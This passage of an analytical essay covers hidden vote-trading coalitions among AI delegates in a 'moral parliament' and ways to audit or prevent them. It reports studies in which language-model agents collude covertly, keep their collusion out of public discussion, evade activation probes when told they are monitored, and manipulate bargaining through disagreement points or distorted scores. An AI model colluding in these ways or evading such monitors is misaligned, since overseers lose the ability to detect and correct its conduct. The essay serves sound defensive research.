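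The same comparison would help with delegates that share a base model. If A departs because of the model's errors, it should do so about as often however much the motion matters to B. If A is favouring B, its departures should be concentrated on motions with high stakes for B. The evaluators can provide B's stakes in each motion.

Friends might still vote alike because they share an interest in a particular bill. *Logrolling in Congress* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini, 2023) ruled this out by comparing different votes on the same bill in the House of Representatives. Members still tended to follow the majority of their university friends, and this tendency was strongest when the bill did not concern their own agenda, party, state or committee colleagues. A moral parliament could run the same check whenever it votes on several amendments to one motion.

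Battaglini and colleagues also found that members who gave such support and members who received it were both more likely to be promoted later, but neither group got more of its own legislation through. A favour may therefore be repaid with something other than a vote. In a moral parliament, B could repay A by putting A's motions on the agenda or leaving A's clauses alone when editing, which a test that counts only votes would miss.

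### Who gains, and what regret can measure

The auditor can estimate the gains by recounting each ballot with sincere votes and asking the evaluators to score the difference. In the example, sincere voting would have defeated all the bills, but 30 of A's bills and 30 of B's passed. With the earlier payoffs of 3 to a bill's champion and −2 to each other delegate, A and B each gain 30 × 3 − 30 × 2 = 30, and C loses 120.

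These totals would be the same if only nine of the sessions had been shared, because each bill passes or fails separately. The gains therefore show whether C is being harmed but not whether the favours are connected, so the auditor needs both results.

Economists have proposed auditing sellers by their regret, measured in lost profit. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, use calibrated regret, which measures, for each price a seller has charged, how much more it would have earned by charging the best alternative price on all the same occasions. A seller with low regret is already responding about as well as it can to the market, so it can't be holding its price up for a rival's sake. A regulator can apply this test to one seller at a time, without access to its code and regardless of what its rivals do.

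Testing for calibrated regret is stricter than testing whether a single fixed price would have done better over the whole period. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller manipulates another into high prices, and both profit and pass the weaker test. For prices a seller has never tried, they assume the highest regret that fits the data.

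Votes are easier to audit in this respect because anyone can recount a ballot with one vote changed. A could have avoided a loss of 2 each time by voting against B's bill, so its regret is 60 over 100 sessions, and B's is the same. C has no regret, because it could not have blocked either bill by voting differently. These regrets reverse the sign of the coalition advantage that Nakamura and colleagues use. Subtracting the pair's average regret of 0.6 per session from C's average of 0 gives −0.6, which suggests that the coalition is doing badly, even though C is the only delegate worse off than under sincere voting.

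In a moral parliament, regret has the more basic problem that Human Welfare's delegates also have it when they vote for lentils as part of an open compromise. A regulator can reasonably require low regret from every seller, but a moral parliament that required it of every delegate would ban the compromises it exists to produce. Regret is useful only for votes that no declared deal explains, and even then it shows only that a delegate gave something up.

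The refined audit's result also depends on what the auditor assumes about sellers' costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang tested Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The sellers failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed for much higher costs, since high prices would then have been reasonable. Similarly, if the auditor relied on a delegate's own account of its theory, the delegate could hide its favours to B by claiming that the theory had little objection to B's bills. The auditor should therefore judge the delegate's votes by an account of the theory that the delegate didn't supply.

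### Forcing a vote and changing partners

Voting records can show that the favours of two delegates, A and B, are connected, but not why. To find out, the auditor can copy the parliament just before a session, change A's vote for B's bill to a vote against it, and compare B's later votes with those in an unchanged copy. This is the impulse-response test from the pricing experiments. It needs controls, because sellers in those experiments also reacted to harmless price rises.

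| What the auditor changes | If B then supports A less | If B's support stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A votes against B's bill | B's support depends on A's vote or on what happens to the bill | B may have a fixed habit, share a bias with A, or retaliate only later |
| A supports B's bill, but an outside veto blocks it | B reacts to losing, even if A is loyal | Losing the bill does not by itself explain B's reaction to A's defection |
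| A changes its vote on a motion that doesn't matter to B | B reacts to any unexpected vote | Surprise does not by itself explain B's reaction to A's defection |

The clearest sign of an exchange would be that B reacts strongly to A's defection but not to the two controls. This would not show that the exchange was secret, since B would also be entitled to withdraw its support if A broke an open deal. It also would not show that the threat of losing B's support keeps A loyal. To check that, the auditor could freeze B's policy and search for the voting plan that scores best by A's theory. If A could gain a lot by defecting, the two are following a convention that the threat does not enforce, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found for most pairs of pricing programs. Even if B doesn't react at all, C may still be losing influence because A and B share a voting habit.

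A language model's outputs vary from run to run, so one comparison is not enough. Suppose B normally supports A's bill 80% of the time. If a defection lowers this to 40%, the auditor can usually detect the difference with about 20 runs of each version, but a drop to only 70% requires about 290 runs of each.

In a re-matching test, the auditor replaces B with a delegate for the same theory from a separate training run, and freezes both delegates so that they can't form a new convention. If the favours disappear, A's habits were probably specific to the original B. If they continue, both training runs may have produced the same general rule, the habit may come from the base model, or A may be responding to the name of B's theory. The auditor could test the last possibility by giving that name to another delegate.

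If the delegates are prompted models, there may be no separate training runs to mix. The nearest equivalent is to erase the delegates' notes and voting history. If the favours then stop, they depended on what the delegates had recorded about each other. If the favours continue, the cause is probably in the prompts or the models.

Tests on copies also have limits. Hartline, Long and Zhang warn that testing can cover only a tiny share of the situations a pricing algorithm may face, and they cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of bad behaviour hidden from inspectors. They prefer to audit data from actual use. A moral parliament can look for paired departures in its real record, then use copies to investigate the pairs that stand out.

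### Reading messages and internal activity

Reading the delegates' messages can catch those that openly propose a secret deal, but it can't catch a tacit exchange. Delegates can also disguise their messages as ordinary discussion, and the *Colosseum* experiments showed that what agents write may not match what they do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists covert coordination among the ways agents could evade monitoring. It also notes that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last.

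Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that public discussion can reveal little about a secret coalition. They simulated committees of three to eight language-model agents, some of which had secret instructions to steer the vote towards the worse of two options. In 57% of 1,000 attempts at collusion, none of the colluders argued publicly for that option before the vote. A classifier given the option each member argued for in each round detected only 5% of the attempts, at a threshold that flagged 1% of episodes without collusion.

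Several studies from 2026 instead examine the models' activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise some property from these activations. Researchers usually report how well a probe performs as its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random colluding case higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

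Rose and colleagues trained probes on four-member committees in which two members had private instructions to collude. The probes separated colluding from honest committees perfectly. When the researchers applied them to a card game in which colluders passed signals through table talk, the best method for each model scored at least 0.99. The probes did worse on tasks with a different structure, such as sabotaging a code review. There, the best method for one of the models caught 38% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

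But Mohsin and Rahman found that such probes mostly detect the instruction to collude. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe could (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. This matters a great deal for tacit exchange, where no delegate is told to collude.

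They also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to collude. It still distinguished colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations contain some trace of the decision. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of this probe caught 45% of collusion attempts in normal use. If one session in 100 involved collusion, more than two thirds of the probe's alarms would be false.

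A learned coalition might more closely resemble another experiment by Mohsin and Rahman, who trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights without mentioning it in any prompt. The probe trained on agents instructed to collude ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (0.995). But its usual alarm threshold also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups, so an auditor would have to reset it. The agents also learned the goal by imitating colluders who had instructions, rather than developing the habit by themselves.

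Evidence that probes can detect unprompted collusion is weaker. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that could approve each other's work but could not properly check it. Three of five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. Only two of the 229 episodes they classed as collusive contained an explicit statement of collusion, and they are unsure whether the rest showed collusion or poor judgement. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on published episodes from the same line of research, although the agents in those episodes discussed the collusion openly and a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89.

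*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) describes a method for detecting collusion without labelled examples. It translates activations into words the model is disposed to say, then looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the other agents. On the committee tasks it averaged 0.921 across four models, compared with 0.993 for trained probes. With four agents, it can split them into two pairs but can't tell which pair is colluding.

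The method also assumes that honest agents have the same role. On tasks where agents had different roles and it had only one observation of each agent, its score fell to 0.519, which is close to chance. Moral delegates have different roles by design. Two consequentialist delegates would naturally share concepts about welfare that a Kantian delegate lacked, and the method might flag them for that alone.

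Delegates might also learn to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their activations, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the monitor's threshold restored much of the lost detection. But these agents were only following a prompt. If a designer penalised delegates in training whenever a monitor raised an alarm, the delegates might learn to conceal their coalition instead of giving it up.

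## Preventing undisclosed coalitions by design

Designers can try to make undisclosed coalitions unprofitable or impossible rather than rely on detecting them. Two delegates can sustain a tacit exchange of votes if each gains from it, can tell whether the other is still cooperating, expects to deal with the other again, and can retaliate by withdrawing its own support. Removing any one of these conditions should end an exchange that rests on the threat of retaliation, though it may not end one that continues out of habit. Open bargaining depends on most of the same conditions, so every safeguard risks preventing some legitimate compromises.

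### Computing the compromise

The most direct way to remove the gain from collusion is to take the decision away from the delegates. Evaluators score each option by each theory, and a formula picks the compromise. Variance voting already works roughly like this, but it adds the theories' scores together, so it has to put them on a common scale. The Nash bargaining solution, the standard formula in bargaining theory, doesn't need a common scale.

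It starts from a disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. For each option, the formula multiplies together the parties' gains over that outcome, and the option with the largest product wins. Options that leave any party worse off than the disagreement point don't qualify. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this to moral theories by raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence:

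(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ is the option's value according to theory i, dᵢ is the value of the disagreement point, and pᵢ is the credence. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

Suppose two theories each have a credence of 50%. Each values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, a compromise at 0.7 and the disagreement point at 0. Either favourite gives a product of 0, a coin toss between them gives 0.5, and the compromise gives 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the formula picks the compromise for any credences between 30% and 70%. At 80% and 20%, it picks a lottery with a one-third chance of the favourite of the theory with the higher credence and a two-thirds chance of the compromise.

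The formula also works well in the three-delegate parliament. Suppose credences are equal and the disagreement point is sincere majority voting, which gives everyone 0. When each bill lowers the other delegates' payoffs by 2, passing only A's and B's bills would give C −4, so that outcome doesn't qualify, and the formula passes none of the bills. When each bill lowers the others' payoffs by 1, the formula passes all three and everyone gets 1. A and B can't gain by making C worse off, because they have no votes to exchange.

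Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use credence to set the disagreement point instead. Each theory owns a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to its credence, and can spend that share as it likes if it makes no deal. In one of their examples, a donor gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating anyone. If the theories make no deal, half the money funds fertility treatment, half funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories would prefer to buy malaria nets, so the formula spends everything on nets.

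Their version omits the exponents, which matters if some theories are near-copies of others. In their example, an option that gives two parties gains of 4 and 4 beats one that gives 2 and 6, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12. But if the second party enters as two identical theories with the same gains, the second option wins, because 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 is more than 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. With the exponents, splitting a theory into copies doesn't change the result, because the copies' credences add up to the original's.

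The case for computed bargaining rests on arguments and worked examples, and neither team tested it with learned evaluators. Both versions represent each theory's preferences as numbers, which suits welfare better than absolute prohibitions. A formula also can't generate new options, as a negotiator might. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that maximising expected value on suitably adjusted scales was better than bargaining. In the published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they judge bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

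### What remains open to manipulation

Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and the designer has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one that gives each theory the worst score it assigns to any available option. Their example of a grant-maker with four applications shows how a delegate could exploit this disagreement point.

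| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the two theories have equal credence. Without the rat research, the worst scores are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease then wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, because the other two applications have products of zero. With the rat research, the worst scores are −50 and 0. Cash then wins with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication. Neither theory would fund the rat research, but adding it to the list moves the decision towards the humans-only theory.

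Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from options that no other option beats. This excludes the rat research, since the leaflets are better by one theory and as good by the other. A delegate could evade the rule by proposing a version of the research that its own theory values at 10.1. No other option scores as high by that theory, so the new version isn't excluded and has the same effect as the original. A disagreement point that delegates can't influence, such as doing nothing, would be safer.

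Whoever divides decisions into motions also has power over the result. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory slightly favors killing the one but puts much more weight on reducing extinction risk, while the other slightly favors helping the homeless but puts much more weight on not killing. If the formula settles both questions together, Jenny lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 under each theory on a scale from −10 to 10. If it settles them separately, the result is a coin toss on each question, with an expected value of 0 under both theories.

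Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a motion should cover whatever plans the agent can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily consider both questions together, but no human can settle a whole lifetime's choices at once. Under the same principle, an AI system that can weigh hundreds of decisions at a time would need much larger motions.

The scores are the third weak point. A theory can gain if its evaluator misstates how good a compromise is, although exaggerating every score achieves nothing. In the example with values of 1, 0.7 and 0, if one theory's evaluator reports the compromise as 0.4 instead of 0.7, the formula gives that theory its favourite a sixth of the time and the compromise otherwise. By the true scores, the theory's expected value rises from 0.7 to 0.75, while the other's falls to about 0.58. Evaluators should therefore never be rewarded for what the parliament decides,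 because training could then teach them to distort their scores, perhaps in one another's favour.

### A public register of deals

A less drastic safeguard lets delegates negotiate but requires them to record every deal in a public register, where any other delegate can offer better terms before the deal takes effect. Nobody appears to have tested such a register. The nearest theoretical model is Kaczmarek and colleagues' market, in which representatives of moral theories sign contracts whenever both sides gain.

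If software enforces the registered deals, delegates don't need to remember who owes them a favour or punish anyone who breaks a promise. These deals can therefore still work when delegates lose their memory, can't see each other's votes and can't retaliate. Tacit exchanges can't survive those conditions, so the register is more useful in combination with safeguards that impose them than by itself.

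A register would not by itself remove the motive for hidden deals. Suppose A and B register their exchange in the three-delegate parliament. C can break it up by offering A its vote for nothing. B, now left out too, can propose an exchange with C that benefits them both. A can then offer B its own vote for nothing, and the bidding can continue indefinitely. A deadline would stop the bidding, but any pair would still prefer to hide its deal so that the third delegate can't outbid it. The register removes the reason for secrecy only when nobody would want to break up the deal.

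The designer could refuse any deal that leaves an outsider worse off than sincere voting would. This rule would block A and B's exchange but allow all three bills to pass when each bill lowers the other delegations' payoffs by only 1. It would also let any small delegation veto a compromise that harms it even slightly, and give A and B even more reason to keep their deal off the register.

Preventing undisclosed coalitions by design would require making unregistered favours impossible. The parliament could count the sincere vote that each delegate's evaluator predicts after the debate, unless a registered deal covers that motion. A delegate could then neither use its vote as an unregistered favour nor retaliate by withdrawing one. But delegate A could still register a gift of votes to B, asking for nothing, and B could do the same for A a month later. Delegates could also help each other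 through the options they propose or the clauses they leave alone. And every mistake by an evaluator would become a wrong vote that no delegate could correct.

### Hiding votes from delegates but not from the auditor

If a delegate can't see how another delegate voted, it can't tell whether to reward or punish that delegate. In Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, people were about half as willing to support another member's first bill when votes were secret. Hiding rivals' output had only a modest effect on Calzolari and colleagues' learned sellers, while hiding prices had a more noticeable effect on the prompted DeepSeek sellers that Keppo and colleagues tested.

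Figure skating offers a test outside the laboratory. Judges in Olympic winter sports tended to give higher marks to athletes from their own countries. In ski jumping, other judges on the panel compensated for this, but in figure skating, judges appear to have traded votes and marked in blocs. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union concealed which judge had given which mark to disrupt such deals. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reform.

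This result counts against anonymity as skating practised it. It is weaker evidence about secrecy among delegates, since the Union changed several other rules at the same time. The compatriot advantage also includes ordinary national bias as well as traded votes, so trading could have fallen while bias rose. Anonymity could have increased bias because, as Zitzewitz points out, it also frustrated most attempts by outsiders to monitor the judges. A moral parliament could avoid this by showing every ballot to the auditor while hiding them all from the delegates.

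How judges were selected may have mattered as much as secrecy. Biased judges were more likely to reach the Olympics in figure skating, where national federations chose the judges, and less likely in ski jumping, where a central body chose them. Similarly, a designer who keeps the delegates that win the most for their theories could end up selecting for collusion. Selecting delegates for how accurately they represent their theories would avoid this, but might produce poorer negotiators.

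Secrecy also depends on what the parliament announces. With delegations of 40, 35 and 25 seats voting as blocs, every combination has a different total, so publishing that a motion received 65 votes reveals which delegations supported it. Announcing only the winner helps, but in the three-delegate parliament under majority rule, A can still infer from a failed bill that B defected. Secret ballots would work best with a real lottery or a chamber of many small delegations.

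Open bargaining suffers because partners can't check whether the other side kept its promise. Software that casts the promised votes would solve this. Excluded delegates also lose the chance to notice a pair that keeps winning together, so they depend more on the auditor.

### Breaking continuity

A delegate that begins each session with no record of earlier ones can't return a favour or punish a defector. With a prompted model, the designer only has to delete its notes and the voting history. A trained delegate's habits are in its weights, so the designer would also have to reward it only for the current session, so that training never reinforces a favour because it was returned later. The pricing experiments give this some support, since Q-learners without memory earned little above the competitive profit. But Banchio and Mantegazza's account of correlated errors suggests that removing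 memory doesn't fully prevent collusion.

Delegates would also have to vote on all of a session's motions at once. If they voted on one motion at a time, they could return favours within the session, as some of Fischbacher and Schudy's subjects did.

Forgetting would prevent legitimate trades over time, such as a concession this month for support next month, unless the register carries them forward. Another remedy is to combine many motions into one omnibus decision. Delegates can then trade across issues without waiting for a favor to be returned, which also solves Jenny's problem. But 20 yes-or-no motions make more than a million possible packages, and under majority rule two delegations could still agree on a package without regard for the third. An omnibus vote therefore needs a bargaining formula or some other protection for minorities.

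The designer could also counter repetition by changing partners, training several delegates for each theory in separate runs and never seating two from the same run together. Conventions between particular partners should then fail, as they mostly did among re-matched frozen Q-learners, because each delegate's habits fit a partner it no longer faces.

Rotation weakens enforced bargains too. Suppose A keeps its seat while the designer draws B's delegate at random from a pool of ten each session, and A can recognise each one. If A cheats one of them, it loses only the exchange with that delegate, which it expects to meet in one session out of ten. The discount factor A needs to keep cooperating rises from 2/3 to 20/21, or about 0.95. If A instead holds the whole theory responsible for what any of its delegates does, the threshold returns to 2/3, so the record should not let delegates build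 a reputation for each theory.

Rotating partners may not stop language models from colluding, because what they have learned about reciprocity isn't tied to a particular partner. Their training data includes accounts of legislators trading votes, so a model can try the same with any partner trained on similar text. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers, for example, reached high prices without joint training. Rotation is therefore a better safeguard for delegates trained from scratch than for prompted ones. It may even increase compromise, since Ecoffet and Lehman's subagents compromised more after training against unknown opponents.

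Varying the base models seems to do little against tacit exchange. *Institutional AI*, the 2026 experiment with two-good markets, compared pairs of sellers that used the same model with pairs that used different ones. With no rules restraining them, the three mixed pairs averaged 3.22 on a collusion scale from 0 to 4, and the three same-model pairs averaged 2.98. Lee also found no reliable benefit from mixing. Variety is still useful because delegates with different base models are less likely to share errors that an auditor could mistake for collusion. However, some delegates may then run on weaker models and represent their theories badly.

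### Instructions and enforced rules

The same experiment offers the best available comparison between telling agents not to collude and penalising them when they appear to. It used the market from Lin and colleagues' study, where two firms can collude by dividing two goods between them. The sellers were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

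In the ungoverned regime, the firms sought profit. In the "constitutional" regime, their prompts also included a notice banning them from colluding, dividing markets and restricting output, and warning that their decisions might be watched. In the "institutional" regime, a program monitored the public production figures for signs of coordination. It could issue a warning, then take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and finally suspend the firm. Firms could recover their standing by diversifying, and each round they received a notice of their status and how to improve it.

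The study measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares for each good, which gives 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. It measured specialisation by how unevenly each firm divided its output between the goods. The table compares both with the level expected if the firms competed in a single round. The tier, from 0 to 4, combines the two measures, and 4 means severe collusion.

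| Measure | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered Grok's average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced rules lowered the tier for all six pairs. Enforcement produced 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs went without any action. A conceptual companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, argues more generally that designers should make compliance an agent's best response instead of relying on its training or prompt.

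The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the program penalised concentration and specialisation, and the study judged its success by the same measures. Firms could have learned to spread their output across both goods while still producing too little, and the tiers would not have reflected it. Second, the institutional firms also received specific advice every round, so some of the improvement may have come from the advice rather than the fines. A fourth regime with the same advice but no fines would have separated the two effects.

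According to *Institutional AI*, deterring collusion requires that the probability of a penalty, multiplied by its size, be at least the gain from colluding. A and B each gain 1 per session from their exchange. If an audit catches them in one session out of ten, the penalty must be at least 10. If the same audit wrongly penalises honest delegates in one session out of a hundred, each of them loses an average of 0.1 per session with a penalty of 10.

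A moral parliament has no obvious equivalent of a fine for collusion. Taking votes away from a delegate would reduce the weight of its theory, even though the principal considers the theory no less probable than before. The parliament could cancel the suspect votes and recount, but a colluding pair caught one time in ten would still keep 90% of its gains. Replacing a delegate would not deter one that cares only about its theory, because its successor would serve the same theory. The designer could penalize collusion during training, but this might teach delegates to hide it.

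The program also can't punish every vote a delegate casts against its own theory, because open compromises consist of such votes. If it punished them all, delegates might stop compromising. It would need to use the register to tell which votes a declared deal covers.

### Rewarding informers

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid's *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-Agent AI* (2026), as *Institutional AI* summarises it, sorts the methods people use against cartels into five groups and matches them with measures for AI agents. The groups are sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design and structural measures, and governance. The paper also lists open problems, including how to assign responsibility, deal with agents that change identity, tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and keep up with agents that adapt. A parliament's designer controls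 who holds each seat, so changing identities should be a minor problem there, but telling collusion from cooperation is harder than in most markets.

Leniency is the only method on the list that the other safeguards don't already include. Competition authorities reduce or cancel the penalty for a firm that reports its own cartel, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A parliament could similarly reward a delegate that reports an exchange. If A has a discount factor of 0.9, continuing the exchange at 1 per session is worth 10 to it. If A votes against B's bill and reports B in the same session, it gets 3 immediately and nothing from the exchange afterwards, so the reward must be worth more than 7 for reporting to benefit A.

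Giving that reward in votes would distort the theories' influence, as a fine would. A large reward could also tempt delegates to accuse honest rivals, so a report should start an audit rather than settle the matter. Leniency works best for explicit deals, because a delegate that has only learned a collusive habit may have nothing it can recognise and confess. Even a delegate with something to confess may lie, as some models did in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment.

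The table sets out the safeguards by the condition each one removes.

| Safeguard | Condition removed | Evidence | Cost to legitimate compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed bargaining | Gain | Theory and worked examples (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt; Kaczmarek and colleagues) | No newly negotiated options; poor fit with absolute prohibitions |
| Enforced penalties | Gain | 90 market runs, with large reductions in market division (*Institutional AI*) | May punish open bargains unless a register identifies them |
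| Written prohibition | None directly | 90 market runs, with no reliable effect (*Institutional AI*) | Delegates may refuse to compromise |
| Leniency for informers | Gain, by making partners less trustworthy | Human competition policy; untested on moral delegates | False accusations; rewards may distort influence |
| Register with binding deals, sincere votes otherwise | Ability to retaliate | Reasoning only | Evaluator errors become votes; bidding may not settle |
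| Ballots visible only to the auditor | View of others' votes | Mixed results in experiments; anonymity failed to reduce bias in skating (Zitzewitz) | Partners can't verify promises without software |
| No memory between sessions | Repetition and ability to retaliate | Indirect, from pricing programs | No trades over time without a register |
| One omnibus decision | Repetition | Reasoning and worked examples | Too many packages to compare; majorities can exclude others |
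| Separately trained, rotating delegates | Repetition | Strong for frozen Q-learners, doubtful for language models | Partners can't build trust |
| Varied base models | Shared habits and errors | Little or no effect on collusion (*Institutional AI*; Lee) | Weaker models may represent theories badly |
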